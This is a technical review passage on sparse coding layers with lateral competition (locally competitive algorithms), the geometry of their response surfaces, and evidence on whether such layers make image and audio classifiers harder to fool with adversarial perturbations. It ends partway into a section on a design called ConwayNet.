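Olshausen and Field developed sparse coding layers in the 1990s as a model of primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images. The units in such a layer compete to account for the input. This competition turns and lengthens a unit's gradient by amounts that depend on the angles between the weight vectors.

### The sparse coding objective

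The model assumes that an image is a sum of patterns plus noise. The patterns are the units' weight vectors, and each output aⱼ is the amount of pattern wⱼ in the image. For a given input x, the outputs of a layer with k units are the nonnegative numbers that minimise

E = ½‖x − (a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ)‖₂² + λ(a₁ + … + aₖ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activity. A larger λ leaves more outputs at exactly zero. The penalty is particularly important in an overcomplete layer, which has more units than input coordinates, because many combinations of patterns can then reconstruct the same image.

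In 2008, Rozell and colleagues proposed a family of recurrent networks that solve this problem, called locally competitive algorithms (LCA). Each unit has an internal state uₖ, comparable to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. In the version that Paiton and colleagues use, it changes over time according to

τ·duₖ/dt = wₖ·x − Σⱼ≠ₖ (wₖ·wⱼ)aⱼ − uₖ, with aₖ = max(uₖ − λ, 0)

The first term, wₖ·x, is the feedforward drive, the ordinary pre-activation without a bias. The sum is the lateral inhibition, in which each active unit j inhibits unit k in proportion to j's output and to the overlap wₖ·wⱼ of their weight vectors. The last term makes the state decay, and the constant τ sets how fast the state changes. A unit becomes active only when its state exceeds the threshold λ.

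For example, let λ = 0.5 and take two units with weight vectors w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. The input (2, 0) drives them with 2 and 1.2. Pointwise units with the same threshold would output 1.5 and 0.7. In the LCA, unit 1 also outputs 1.5, but it inhibits unit 2 by 0.6·1.5 = 0.9. This lowers unit 2's state to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so it outputs 0. At the input (2, 1), both units receive a drive of 2 and inhibit each other equally, so each output settles at 0.94 instead of the pointwise value of 1.5.

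The network learns its weights by minimising the same objective, without labels. After the network settles on a code for a training image, the learning rule adds a small multiple of aₖ(x − x̂) to wₖ, where x̂ is the reconstruction.

### The gradient of an active unit

Assume that all weight vectors have length 1, as is usual in sparse coding. Once the network has settled, uₖ equals the drive minus the inhibition. An active unit also has uₖ = aₖ + λ, so for every active unit k

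Σⱼ (wₖ·wⱼ)aⱼ = wₖ·x − λ

where the sum runs over all active units, including k itself. Let the rows of the matrix W_A be the active weight vectors. If they are linearly independent, the equations have the solution

a = (W_A W_Aᵀ)⁻¹(W_A x − λ1)

where 1 is a list of ones. The code is therefore an affine function of the input (linear plus a constant) as long as the active set stays the same, as in a ReLU network. Its Jacobian is

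J = (W_A W_Aᵀ)⁻¹W_A

which is the pseudoinverse of the matrix whose columns are the active weight vectors. Row k of J is the gradient of unit k, and silent units have a gradient of zero.

Multiplying J by W_Aᵀ gives the identity matrix. The gradient of an active unit therefore has an inner product of 1 with the unit's own weight vector and 0 with every other active weight vector. If an attacker adds a small positive multiple of w₂ to an input that activates units 1 and 2, the LCA raises a₂ and leaves a₁ unchanged. If unit 1 were pointwise, a₁ would change too, because w₂ overlaps with w₁.

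To find the gradient of unit k, subtract from wₖ its projection onto the span of the other active weight vectors, then divide the remainder by its squared length. With both units active in the example, the remainder is

(1, 0) − 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Its squared length is 0.64, so the gradient of unit 1 is (1, −0.75), which points 37 degrees away from w₁. When unit 2 is inactive, nothing is subtracted and the gradient is (1, 0). The general rule for coupled layers gives the first gradient as 1.56w₁ − 0.94w₂.

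This derivation assumes that each input has a single code, which is generally true for the threshold function above because the objective is convex. *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm* (Paiton, 2019) describes a variant with a hard threshold, where a unit outputs its full state once it exceeds λ. When noise disturbed its outputs, that network settled on a different code for the same image, so its response depended on more than the input.

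### The bend and the path of an attack

Adding a third unit with weight vector (0.6, −0.8) makes the example symmetric. As long as unit 1 is active, its output depends on the second input coordinate in three ways:

| Second coordinate | Active units | Output a₁ | Gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.25 | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.31 | (1, −0.75) | 1.25 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | (1, 0) only | x₁ − 0.5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
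| below −0.25 | (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8) | x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.31 | (1, 0.75) | 1.25 |

The inputs for which unit 1 outputs exactly 1 form a line with two corners. Near the horizontal axis, which is the direction of w₁, the line is vertical at x₁ = 1.5. Above and below, it slants away from the origin. At x₂ = 1.25, x₁ must be 2.25 to produce the same output, because a competing unit accounts for part of the image. This bending away from the origin is called exo-origin curvature, and bending towards it would be endo-origin curvature.

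An attacker who starts at (2, 1) and follows the gradient of unit 1 moves along (1, −0.75), towards the horizontal axis. At (3, 0.25) the competing unit becomes inactive, and the path turns 37 degrees and continues parallel to w₁. Paiton and colleagues predict this path for surfaces that bend away from the origin. The attack therefore removes the part of the image that matches the competing unit, and after that only adds more of unit 1's own pattern.

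The direction of the bend depends on the sign of the overlap. Two units with a negative overlap excite each other. If the only other unit had the weight vector (−0.6, 0.8), the surface of unit 1 would bend towards the origin once x₂ exceeded 1. But if the layer also had a unit with weight vector (0.6, 0.8), that unit would become active first, and the one with the negative overlap would stay inactive. An overcomplete layer often has a better-matched unit, which may help explain why exo-origin curvature dominates in trained networks.

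### Why competition can increase sensitivity

The inner product of ∇aₖ and wₖ is 1, and it cannot exceed the product of their lengths. Since wₖ has length 1, the gradient has a length of at least 1, which is the gradient length of an active pointwise unit. The length is exactly 1 only if wₖ is perpendicular to all the other active weight vectors. In general it is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between wₖ and the span of the other active weight vectors. This gives 1.25 for the 53 degrees in the example, 2 for 30 degrees and 5.8 for 10 degrees.

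A small perturbation can therefore change an LCA unit's output more than a pointwise unit's, even though inhibition lowers the LCA unit's output. The table compares the shortest l2 perturbations for three goals, starting from (2, 1). Both units have the same weights and a threshold of 0.5, but at this input the pointwise unit outputs 1.5 and the LCA unit outputs 0.94.

| Attacker's goal | LCA unit | Pointwise unit |
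|---|---|---|
| Raise the output by 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Raise the output to 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Silence the unit | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The LCA unit is harder to drive to a given high output than the pointwise unit because it starts lower. If its overlaps are all nonnegative, its output never exceeds the pointwise unit's, so it never needs a shorter perturbation to reach a given level. But its output is easier to raise by a given amount and much easier to silence.

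The effect on a classifier depends on how it combines the outputs. The sum a₁ + a₂ has a gradient of length 1.12 in the LCA and 1.79 in the pointwise layer. The difference a₁ − a₂ has a gradient of length 2.24 in the LCA and 0.89 in the pointwise layer. Competition suppresses changes that the two units share and amplifies differences between them.

This amplification can be strong when weight vectors are nearly parallel. Suppose the weight vectors of two units are 10 degrees apart and an input of length 10 points along the second. With λ = 0.5, the second unit outputs 9.5 and the first outputs 0. Turning the input by 10 degrees to align with the first weight vector, a change of length 1.7, swaps these outputs. In a pointwise layer, the same change would raise the first unit's output only from 9.3 to 9.5. The swap can change the classifier's answer if the two units have different readout weights,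 but it is harmless if those weights are similar.

Such long gradients occur only in a narrow part of the input space. Two units with overlap c are active together only if, after subtracting λ from both drives, the weaker is more than c times the stronger. For vectors 10 degrees apart, the weaker must be more than 98% of the stronger. The Paiton thesis found that the weight vectors of LCA networks lie closer together as the number of units grows from two to four times the number of pixels. This strengthens the competition and increases the maximum possible gradient length.

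### The origin of the curvature account

Neuroscientists studied curved response surfaces before anyone connected them with adversarial attacks. Starting in 1990, Zetzsche and colleagues argued that such a surface indicates an AND-like operation on the input. A unit with exo-origin curvature, unlike a pointwise unit, responds fully only if its pattern is present and competing patterns are absent. Zetzsche and colleagues also argued that such units need an overcomplete sparse code to cover the space of images well.

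In the talk abstract *Towards a unified geometry of non-linearities in visual neurons*, Field proposed a single geometry for many separate findings about visual neurons. It assigned one curvature parameter to each dimension of a neuron's input, with positive values indicating greater selectivity and negative values indicating invariance. For most neurons, the great majority of dimensions were flat.

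Golden, Vilankar and colleagues (2016) developed the idea for sparse coding in *Conjectures regarding the nonlinear geometry of visual neurons*. They associate exo-origin curvature with selectivity and endo-origin curvature with tolerance, as in complex cells, which respond to a pattern at several positions. The ellipses of the function x₁² + 2x₂² have endo-origin curvature because they bend toward the origin on either side of an axis. Golden and colleagues showed that overcomplete sparse coding can produce exo-origin curvature with both simple synthetic data and natural scenes. The units reproduced effects that researchers had explained separately, such as end-stopping, where a cell's response falls when a line becomes too long. Standard sparse coding did not produce endo-origin curvature.

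In *A geometric approach to sparse coding yields insight into nonlinear responses*, Vilankar, Golden and Field (2016) varied the sparsity penalty λ in a network of three units trained on two-dimensional data with three underlying causes. With λ = 0.001, the response contours were nearly straight and all three units were active for almost every data point. With λ = 0.25, the contours curved, and at most two units were substantially active at any point. Three units are more than are needed to represent two-dimensional data, and the curvature removed much of the resulting redundancy.

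Vilankar and Field (2017), in *Selectivity, hyperselectivity, and the tuning of V1 neurons*, distinguished classic selectivity, the stimulus that excites a neuron most, from hyperselectivity, how quickly the response drops around that stimulus. In the example, a pointwise unit with weight vector (1, 0) has the same preferred direction as the LCA unit, but only the LCA unit's response falls when the input moves far enough along the vertical axis. Vilankar and Field found that the curvature of sparse coding units increased as the code became more overcomplete.

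Curvature also makes a neuron's preferred stimulus harder to measure. Experimenters often map a neuron's receptive field by recording its responses to spots or gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). Field and Vilankar (2017), in *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, found that in codes with four times as many units as input dimensions, this map typically differed from the preferred stimulus by 40 degrees. Each recorded response also depends on the competition that the probe causes between units.

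Some biological evidence supports the link between curvature and selectivity. Paiton and colleagues report that Bölinger and Gollisch found exo-origin curvature in salamander retinal cells that were selective for even contrast across their receptive field. Cells without this selectivity did not tend to have this curvature.

### Measuring curvature in trained networks

Vilankar and Field measured the curvature for individual pairs of units, and Paiton and colleagues extended the measurement to a large sample. They trained LCA networks on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural scenes, after whitening the images to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. The networks had 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, or 2, 4 and 10 times the number of pixels.

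They picked 100 units at random from each network and examined each unit in 600 planes through the input space. The first axis of every plane lay along the unit's weight vector. In 300 of the planes, the second axis was the part of another unit's weight vector perpendicular to the first axis, so the plane also contained the weight vector of a likely competitor. In the other 300, the second axis was a random perpendicular direction. They sampled 900 images on a regular grid in each plane, for a total of 54 million per network.

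Paiton and colleagues took two curves from each plane. The first was the contour on which the unit gave half its maximum response. The second was the unit's response along a straight line perpendicular to the weight vector. They fitted a parabola to each curve and used the coefficient of its squared term to measure curvature. For any pointwise unit, both coefficients are zero.

Both curves showed exo-origin curvature in nearly all the planes that contained a competitor. Curvature was weaker in the random planes. It was strongest in the most overcomplete network. Curvature increased much less between the networks with 2 and 4 times as many units as pixels than between those with 4 and 10 times as many.

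These results extend the two-dimensional picture to 256 dimensions, but the method has a bias. In each plane, Paiton and colleagues measured only the side towards which the competitor's weight vector leans, where competition is likely to be strongest, and mirrored it to obtain the other side. Fitting a parabola also reduces a surface with flat pieces and corners to one number, which describes the overall bend but not the gradient at any particular image.

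### Selectivity for stripes and natural images

Paiton and colleagues next tested whether curved surfaces make units more selective. They compared an LCA network with two autoencoders, one linear and the other with sigmoid units and a penalty for frequent activity. All three had 768 units and learned from a million natural image patches.

Each unit received gratings at the stripe width that best matched its weights, in 16 orientations and 8 positions. Circular variance, the measure of orientation selectivity, is 0 for a unit that responds to only one orientation and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all. LCA units had lower circular variance than units in both other networks, whatever stripe width they preferred. Increasing the number of LCA units improved selectivity much less than replacing pointwise units with LCA units. Neurons recorded in monkey V1 cover the full range of circular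 variance, so some seem to be more selective than units in a single pointwise layer can be.

The three networks had learned different weights, which could explain part of the difference, so a second experiment gave a linear network the same weights as the LCA. For each unit, Paiton and colleagues collected all natural patches that produced at least half of its maximum response. Fewer patches met this threshold for LCA units than for linear units, and those patches lay closer in angle to the weight vector. Making the code more overcomplete reduced the number of patches slightly further in the LCA and had almost no effect in the linear network.

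The control separates the effect of the LCA's computation from that of its weights, but the computation includes both a threshold and inhibition. Even without inhibition, subtracting a threshold from every response reduces the number of images that reach half the maximum. If the largest drive is 4, a linear unit selects every image with a drive of at least 2, while a pointwise unit with a threshold of 0.8 requires at least 2.4. A comparison with pointwise units that had the LCA's weights and threshold would have shown how much of the gain came from inhibition.

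### Targeted attacks on classifiers

For the attack experiments, Paiton and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on MNIST and on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. One network in each pair had an LCA layer, trained without labels, followed by a classifier trained on its outputs. The other was an ordinary network of leaky ReLU units with the same number of trainable weights. They varied the depth (two or three layers) and the number of first-layer units (768 or 1,568 for MNIST, 1,568 or 3,136 for CIFAR-10).

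All the networks were between 98.0% and 98.8% accurate on unaltered MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the LCA networks were between 1 and 5 percentage points less accurate than their partners. In the smallest pair, the LCA network was 56% accurate and its partner was 61% accurate.

The attack targeted a random wrong label for each of the 10,000 test images. It changed every pixel by 0.005 per step according to the sign of the gradient, for up to 500 steps, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. There was no other limit on the perturbation. The attack stopped when the network assigned the wrong label a confidence of 90%, and Paiton and colleagues recorded the mean squared change per pixel.

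A confidence limit is a fair basis for comparing two networks only if confidence means the same thing in both. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 leaves its predictions unchanged but pushes its confidence towards 0 or 100%. Paiton and colleagues therefore divided each network's logits by a constant, chosen to make the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on test images about the same for both networks in each pair.

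The average perturbation needed to reach 90% confidence was larger for the LCA network in all but one comparison. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with a deeper classifier. Moderately increasing the number of LCA units increased curvature but did not improve robustness. Paiton and colleagues suspect the increase was too small, but the longer gradients of units with similar weight vectors could also have offset any benefit.

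In one attack that turned a 1 into a 3, the final image resembled both a 3 and the weight vector of a unit that the attack had activated. On MNIST, the target digit was usually easier to recognise in perturbations of the LCA network than in those of its partner. On CIFAR-10, neither network's perturbations resembled the target class.

Paiton and colleagues did not measure this resemblance, and a larger perturbation is easier to recognise in any case. An earlier experiment in the Paiton thesis, which compared the LCA with a sparse autoencoder, gives their evidence some support. Across 800 examples, the cosine similarity between the perturbations and images from the dataset was higher for the LCA. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the size of the perturbations alone cannot explain this result.

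### Checks for gradient masking

An LCA computes its output over many time steps, and such long chains of computation can mask gradients. Paiton and colleagues checked the gradient values for signs of masking. Their unlimited attack also reached 90% confidence every time, so the gradients were informative enough for the attack to succeed eventually. These results do not rule out partial masking, which would make the attack take a longer route than necessary.

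Paiton and colleagues repeated the test on the smaller two-layer MNIST pair with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises an objective that includes the squared l2 length of the perturbation. This is a useful check because signed steps add l2 length by also changing pixels that barely affect the result. Across several settings of the attack, the LCA network again took more steps to fool and needed larger perturbations. Both methods use gradients, and Paiton and colleagues did not test their prediction that the LCA network has the same advantage against attacks that do not.

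### Possible reasons for the larger perturbations

Paiton and colleagues attribute the result to the bent surfaces. To activate an LCA unit, the attack has to move the image closer to the unit's weight vector, whereas an attack on a pointwise unit can leave the parts of the image perpendicular to that vector unchanged. They believe this additional constraint requires a larger perturbation, but they acknowledge that their geometric argument does not directly address perturbation size.

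The length of the gradient complicates this explanation. In the example, competition made it harder to drive a unit to a given high output but easier to raise its output by a fixed amount or to silence it. An attack on a classifier usually does some of each, so the curvature supports the prediction about direction better than the prediction about size.

Measured robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Suppose that two networks with two classes both change their answer after a perturbation of length 1, but the attack continues until confidence in the wrong class reaches 90%. The wrong class's logit must then exceed the other by 2.2. If the difference grows by 4.4 per unit of length in one network and by 1.1 in the other, the attack stops at 1.5 in the first and at 3 in the second. The second appears twice as robust, although both are equally easy to fool. Matching the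 networks' calibration on ordinary test images makes a gap this large less likely, but it does not guarantee that confidence grows at the same rate along the path of an attack. Paiton and colleagues did not measure the distance from the images to the decision boundary.

The networks they compared also differed in more than the coupling. The LCA layer learned its weights by reconstructing images, while the ordinary network learned them from labels. The ordinary network's first layer also used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but the LCA layer did not.

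The difference in learning could affect robustness. Training on labels leaves random initial components in the weight vectors along directions absent from the training images, while sparse coding removes them. Suppose n is such a direction and only unit k is active. The image has no component along n, so the reconstruction error along n is −aₖ(n·wₖ), and the learning rule changes n·wₖ by a multiple of −aₖ²(n·wₖ). Each step shrinks this component because the component makes the reconstruction worse. The learned weights could therefore make perturbations larger and more recognisable even without competition between the units during the attack.

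Comparing the LCA with a pointwise network whose first layer is fixed to the LCA's weights would distinguish between these explanations. The thesis tests such a network's ordinary accuracy on MNIST. It classified 83% of the digits correctly, compared with 97% for a classifier on the LCA's outputs. The competition made the code more useful for classification, but the gap in accuracy would make a comparison of robustness harder to interpret.

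Another experiment in the Paiton thesis comes closer to the right control by comparing the LCA with a 20-layer LISTA network, a feedforward network that learns to approximate sparse codes. Each network's outputs went to a classifier, and the two classifiers were the same size. Across 100 images, attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the classifier on the LCA. Both networks are meant to produce sparse codes, so the sparsity of the outputs alone probably doesn't explain the difference. It could still come from the learned weights or from how well gradients pass through each network.

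The depth of the classifier also limits the benefit. An attack on a whole network can use any combination of changes that the later layers turn into the wrong answer, without maximising any particular LCA unit. A deeper classifier can respond to more such combinations, which is consistent with the smaller advantage that Paiton and colleagues found with three layers.

Paiton and colleagues compare their design with a defence for MNIST by Schott and colleagues, which also infers a code by repeatedly reducing the reconstruction error. That defence has a separate image-generating network for each digit and chooses the digit whose network explains the image best. Its units also influence one another during inference, but the nonlinearity comes from the generating network rather than from a threshold. Schott and colleagues avoided placing a standard classifier on top because they expected it to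 reintroduce adversarial vulnerability, and Paiton's group agrees.

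## Whether coupled layers make classifiers harder to attack

Paiton and colleagues found that attacks needed larger perturbations to fool small classifiers with an LCA layer, although differences in learned weights could explain the result. Researchers have also tested larger sparse coding networks, winner-take-all layers, normalisation layers and models of visual cortex. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker designs the attack using the coupled network itself or a substitute.

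### A robustness guarantee for sparse coding

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) proves a robustness guarantee for a linear classifier that reads a sparse code. The guarantee covers every perturbation up to a given size, whereas an experiment can only show that certain attacks failed. The units that produce the code can have negative outputs, but otherwise they minimise the same objective as an LCA.

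The guarantee depends on how close the silent units are to becoming active. Let r = x − x̂ be the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct. Every active unit has |wⱼ·r| = λ and every silent unit has |wⱼ·r| ≤ λ, so λ − |wⱼ·r| is unit j's distance from activation. For any s at least as large as the number of active units, the encoder gap τₛ is the smallest distance left after excluding the s units with the smallest distances.

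In the earlier LCA example with three units and λ = 0.5, the input (2, 0) activates only the unit with weight vector (1, 0). This leaves (0.5, 0) of the input unreconstructed, and its inner product with each of the other two weight vectors, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), is 0.3. The encoder gap for s = 1 is therefore 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The theorem requires a perturbation of at most half the gap, or 0.1. The other two units stay silent for any perturbation shorter than 0.25, so the theorem's limit is stricter than necessary here.

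Sulam and colleagues proved that the predicted class cannot change if the l2 length of the perturbation is at most

min{τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c}

where ρ is the lead of the winning logit over the next one, and c is the largest distance between the readout vectors of two classes. The number ηₛ measures overlap. It is 0 if any s weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, and it approaches 1 if some set of s is nearly linearly dependent.

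Overlap weakens the guarantee because it makes the code more sensitive. A perturbation of length ν can change the code by up to ν/√(1 − ηₛ), for the same reason that an LCA unit's gradient grows longer when other active weight vectors lie close to its own. At the input (2, 0.8), the first two units of the example output 1.09 and 0.69. If the classifier chooses whichever class has the more active unit, then ρ is 0.40, c is √2 and η₂ is 0.6, so the second term in the formula is 0.18. This is exactly the distance at which the two outputs become equal. With perpendicular weight vectors and the same difference between the outputs, the term would be 0.28.

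Computing ηₛ takes too long in a large layer, so Sulam and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound, the largest total overlap between one weight vector and s − 1 others. In one of their synthetic tests, which had 120 weight vectors in 100 dimensions, no two vectors overlapped by more than 0.054. The total for 15 active units could still be as high as 14 × 0.054 = 0.76, which would halve the second term. For 20 units it could exceed 1, which would leave no guarantee.

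PGD changed no labels within the guaranteed distance in the synthetic test. For MNIST, Sulam and colleagues trained a layer of 256 units with a penalty on overlap and computed how many of 200 test digits the network classified correctly with a guarantee. The results were comparable to those of randomised smoothing, which needs a separate noisy version of the classifier for each level of protection. However, the encoder gap is at most λ, so the guaranteed distance is at most λ/2, or 0.15 for the larger of their two settings of λ. Raising λ further leaves fewer units to describe the image, which can lower accuracy.

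The theorem does not compare sparse coding with other layers, so it cannot show that competition between units makes a classifier harder to attack. It is also hard to apply to convolutional layers, where copies of the same filter at neighbouring positions can overlap strongly.

### Attacks on sparse coding networks

Early experiments on larger sparse coding networks used transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to tell photographs of the actress Halle Berry from photographs of other people. They used a convolutional network, DenseNet121, and an iterative version of FGSM to make adversarial examples for 150 held-out images.

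The perturbed images reduced DenseNet121's accuracy to zero and greatly reduced that of four other convolutional networks. The deep sparse coding network's accuracy hardly changed. Random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the perturbations reduced the convolutional networks' accuracy much less, so the size of the perturbations alone did not cause the errors.

Springer and colleagues did not compute a perturbation on the sparse coding network itself. Also, all five convolutional networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, while the sparse coding network learned by reconstructing faces and names. A perturbation made for one convolutional network may transfer to the other four because they share features, and fail on the sparse coding network because its features are different. This could happen even if competition between units had no effect.

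*LCANets* (2022), by Teti and colleagues, reports the first attacks made with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. They replaced the first layer of standard image classifiers with an LCA layer. On UCF-101, a collection of short videos of human actions, PGD defeated the network when the attack had access to the LCA layer. The paper concludes that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks".

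In a conference talk, Teti also showed a query attack on the same data, which estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs. Under this attack, the LCA network was about as robust as the networks it was compared with. Its weakness against PGD therefore suggests that the gradient through an LCA layer was informative, and that the network's earlier robustness to transferred attacks came partly from the attackers not knowing about the layer.

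Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, ran similar tests on sound. Their networks had to recognise the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop" from a list of numbers that summarised the frequencies in each recording. They compared an ordinary network of two convolutional layers with one whose first layer was an LCA and one in which both layers were LCAs. The table gives accuracy under l-infinity attacks on each network:

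| Network | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 86.6% | 43.9% | 1.7% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| One LCA layer | 93.9% | 26.1% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Two LCA layers | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.4% | 58.8% | 56.7% |

The network with one LCA layer was far more vulnerable to PGD than the ordinary network, although it was more accurate on unaltered recordings. It was also more accurate under random noise, at 92.5% compared with 86.3% for the ordinary network at a noise level of 0.03. The long gradients of competing units could explain this combination, but Dibbo and colleagues did not measure gradient lengths.

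The network with two LCA layers looks much more robust, but its results show signs of gradient masking. At ε = 0.03, one step of FGSM lowered accuracy more than many steps of PGD. Tripling PGD's budget lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, whereas a working attack should become steadily more effective as its budget grows.

Dibbo and colleagues also attacked the networks with perturbations made on a substitute network that they had trained on the target's outputs. This test cannot rule out masking, because the perturbations hardly affected any of the networks. At ε = 0.05, they lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 86.6% to 86.0%, about as much as random noise did.

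Sparsity can also help without competition. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compared two linear front ends. One used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes an image by its coordinates along the directions in which the data vary most. The other used sparse PCA, which sets many of the weights in each direction to zero. With FGSM at ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the PCA classifier's accuracy fell below 80%, while the sparse PCA classifier's stayed above 95%. At ε = 0.2, the sparse PCA classifier was still about 70% accurate, while the PCA classifier was close to chance.

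Both front ends have linear, independent units, so competition cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that concentrated weights limit the effect of an l-infinity attack, as in the saturated networks of Nayebi and Ganguli. A sparse coding network may also learn localised weight vectors, so part of its robustness could come from the weights.

A layer by Gao and colleagues uses a different form of competition, in which each filter inhibits the other filters' responses to the features it represents. This makes the filters more distinct. On ImageNet, the layer raised the robust accuracy of ResNet50 by 15.9% under FGSM and by 10.5% under PGD. The gain was also smaller under PGD, the stronger attack, for ResNet101 and ResNet152, so part of the gain may come from making the gradient less useful for a single-step attack.

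### Winner-take-all layers

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) made the largest claims for a coupled layer in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Their k-WTA layer keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. They replaced every ReLU in standard networks with this layer to make the gradient useless to an attacker. In the most robust version, k was a tenth of the number of units.

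They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several gradient attacks and one transferred attack, using an l-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. For each network they reported the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the two k-WTA networks again in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), with a method adapted to the layer and the same budget:

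| Training and activation | No attack | Lowest accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The adapted attack removed the whole advantage. It also showed that k-WTA had undone the benefit of adversarial training, which normally protects a ReLU network fairly well. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds harmful perturbations. The k-WTA layer kept that attack from finding them too, so the network never learned to resist them.

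The cause is the abrupt switch between winners. When a ReLU unit crosses its threshold, its output is zero on both sides, so the next layer notices nothing at first. In a k-WTA layer, unit i can lose its place to unit j when both have the same value c. The output of unit i then drops from c to 0, and that of unit j jumps from 0 to c. If vᵢ and vⱼ list the weights from these units to the next layer, the next layer's pre-activations jump by

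c(vⱼ − vᵢ)

This can change the winners in that layer, and then in the layers after it. With a smaller k, a unit needs a higher value to win, so c and the jumps are larger. Xiao and colleagues also proved that in wide layers with random weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost always changes the set of winners.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct logit and the next highest as they moved an image in a random direction. The gap alternated between nearly flat stretches and jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the input. The gradient gives only the slope of one flat stretch, but most of the change in the output comes from the jumps.

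A standard PGD attack with 400 steps instead of 40 found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance, as the loss rose and fell erratically. The successful attack averaged the gradient over a neighbourhood of the image. This smooths out individual jumps and leaves the overall trend, which still leads to a wrong answer, so the harmful perturbations existed even when the standard attack missed them.

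Xiao and colleagues had tested for gradient masking by transferring perturbations from other networks. These did less damage than the direct gradient attacks, as expected if the network's gradient is informative. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that transferred attacks are often weak, since two networks can differ greatly internally even when they share an architecture. Even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of 13% or even 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also notes that the original tests left out attackers who can query the network.

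In other winner-take-all designs, the winner is random, but more active units are more likely to win. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that such units improved accuracy under PGD by up to two orders of magnitude. Without the randomness, the benefit was much smaller. Since randomness can mask gradients, the large gains are weak evidence that competition itself helps.

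### Normalisation and models of visual cortex

Claims about biologically inspired layers often combine robustness to attack with robustness to noise or blur. The best-known example is VOneNet, from *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020). It puts a fixed model of V1 in front of an ordinary convolutional network. On an ImageNet benchmark that combined white-box attacks with common image corruptions, VOneNets beat the networks they were based on by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%.

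A combined robustness score can hide opposite effects. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) notes that removing VOneNet's filters for fine detail makes the network less robust to white-box attacks but more robust to blur. Blur destroys fine detail, so a network that ignores it loses little, whereas an attacker can perturb whatever the network still uses.

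VOneNet also provides little evidence about coupling between units. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), its front end consists of fixed filters for stripes of various widths and orientations, models of simple and complex cells, and random noise. Teti points out that it lacks the sparsity and lateral competition observed in V1, so its robustness must come from something else, such as the fixed filters or the noise.

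The available experiments use batch normalisation, although divisive normalisation would test the geometry more directly because its iso-response surfaces curve. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* contains a theorem on the worst-case sensitivity of deep normalised networks and experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Soleymani and colleagues treated each image as a matrix of pixel values. Many images are close to low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of the picture.

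Experiments compared two kinds of random noise added to images. Independent noise on every pixel introduces patterns that the original image lacks, while the other kind used only combinations of patterns already in the image. At the same noise level, independent noise reduced accuracy and confidence much more sharply. In one example, the network still classified a 5 correctly after strong noise of the second kind made it look more like an 8 to a person, but barely visible independent noise fooled the same network.

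This agrees with the theorem, in which normalisation magnifies small differences in rank. But neither kind of noise came from an attack, and the comparison was between kinds of noise, not between networks with and without normalisation. The result suggests a direction in which normalised networks are sensitive, but it doesn't show how much smaller an adversarial perturbation could be.

*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) replaces the means and variances in batch normalisation with shrunken estimates, which are less sensitive to unusual values, and reports better accuracy under attack. The control was ordinary batch normalisation, so the result leaves open whether normalising is better than not normalising.

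### ConwayNet and robustness to noise

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a more recent design with lateral inhibition, illustrates the difference between noise and attack. It adds a rule to each layer modelled on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. For each unit, the rule averages the activity of the eight neighbouring positions in the layer's input, then raises or lowers the unit's output according to this average and the unit's own state. Training can change the weights around the rule, but not the rule itself.

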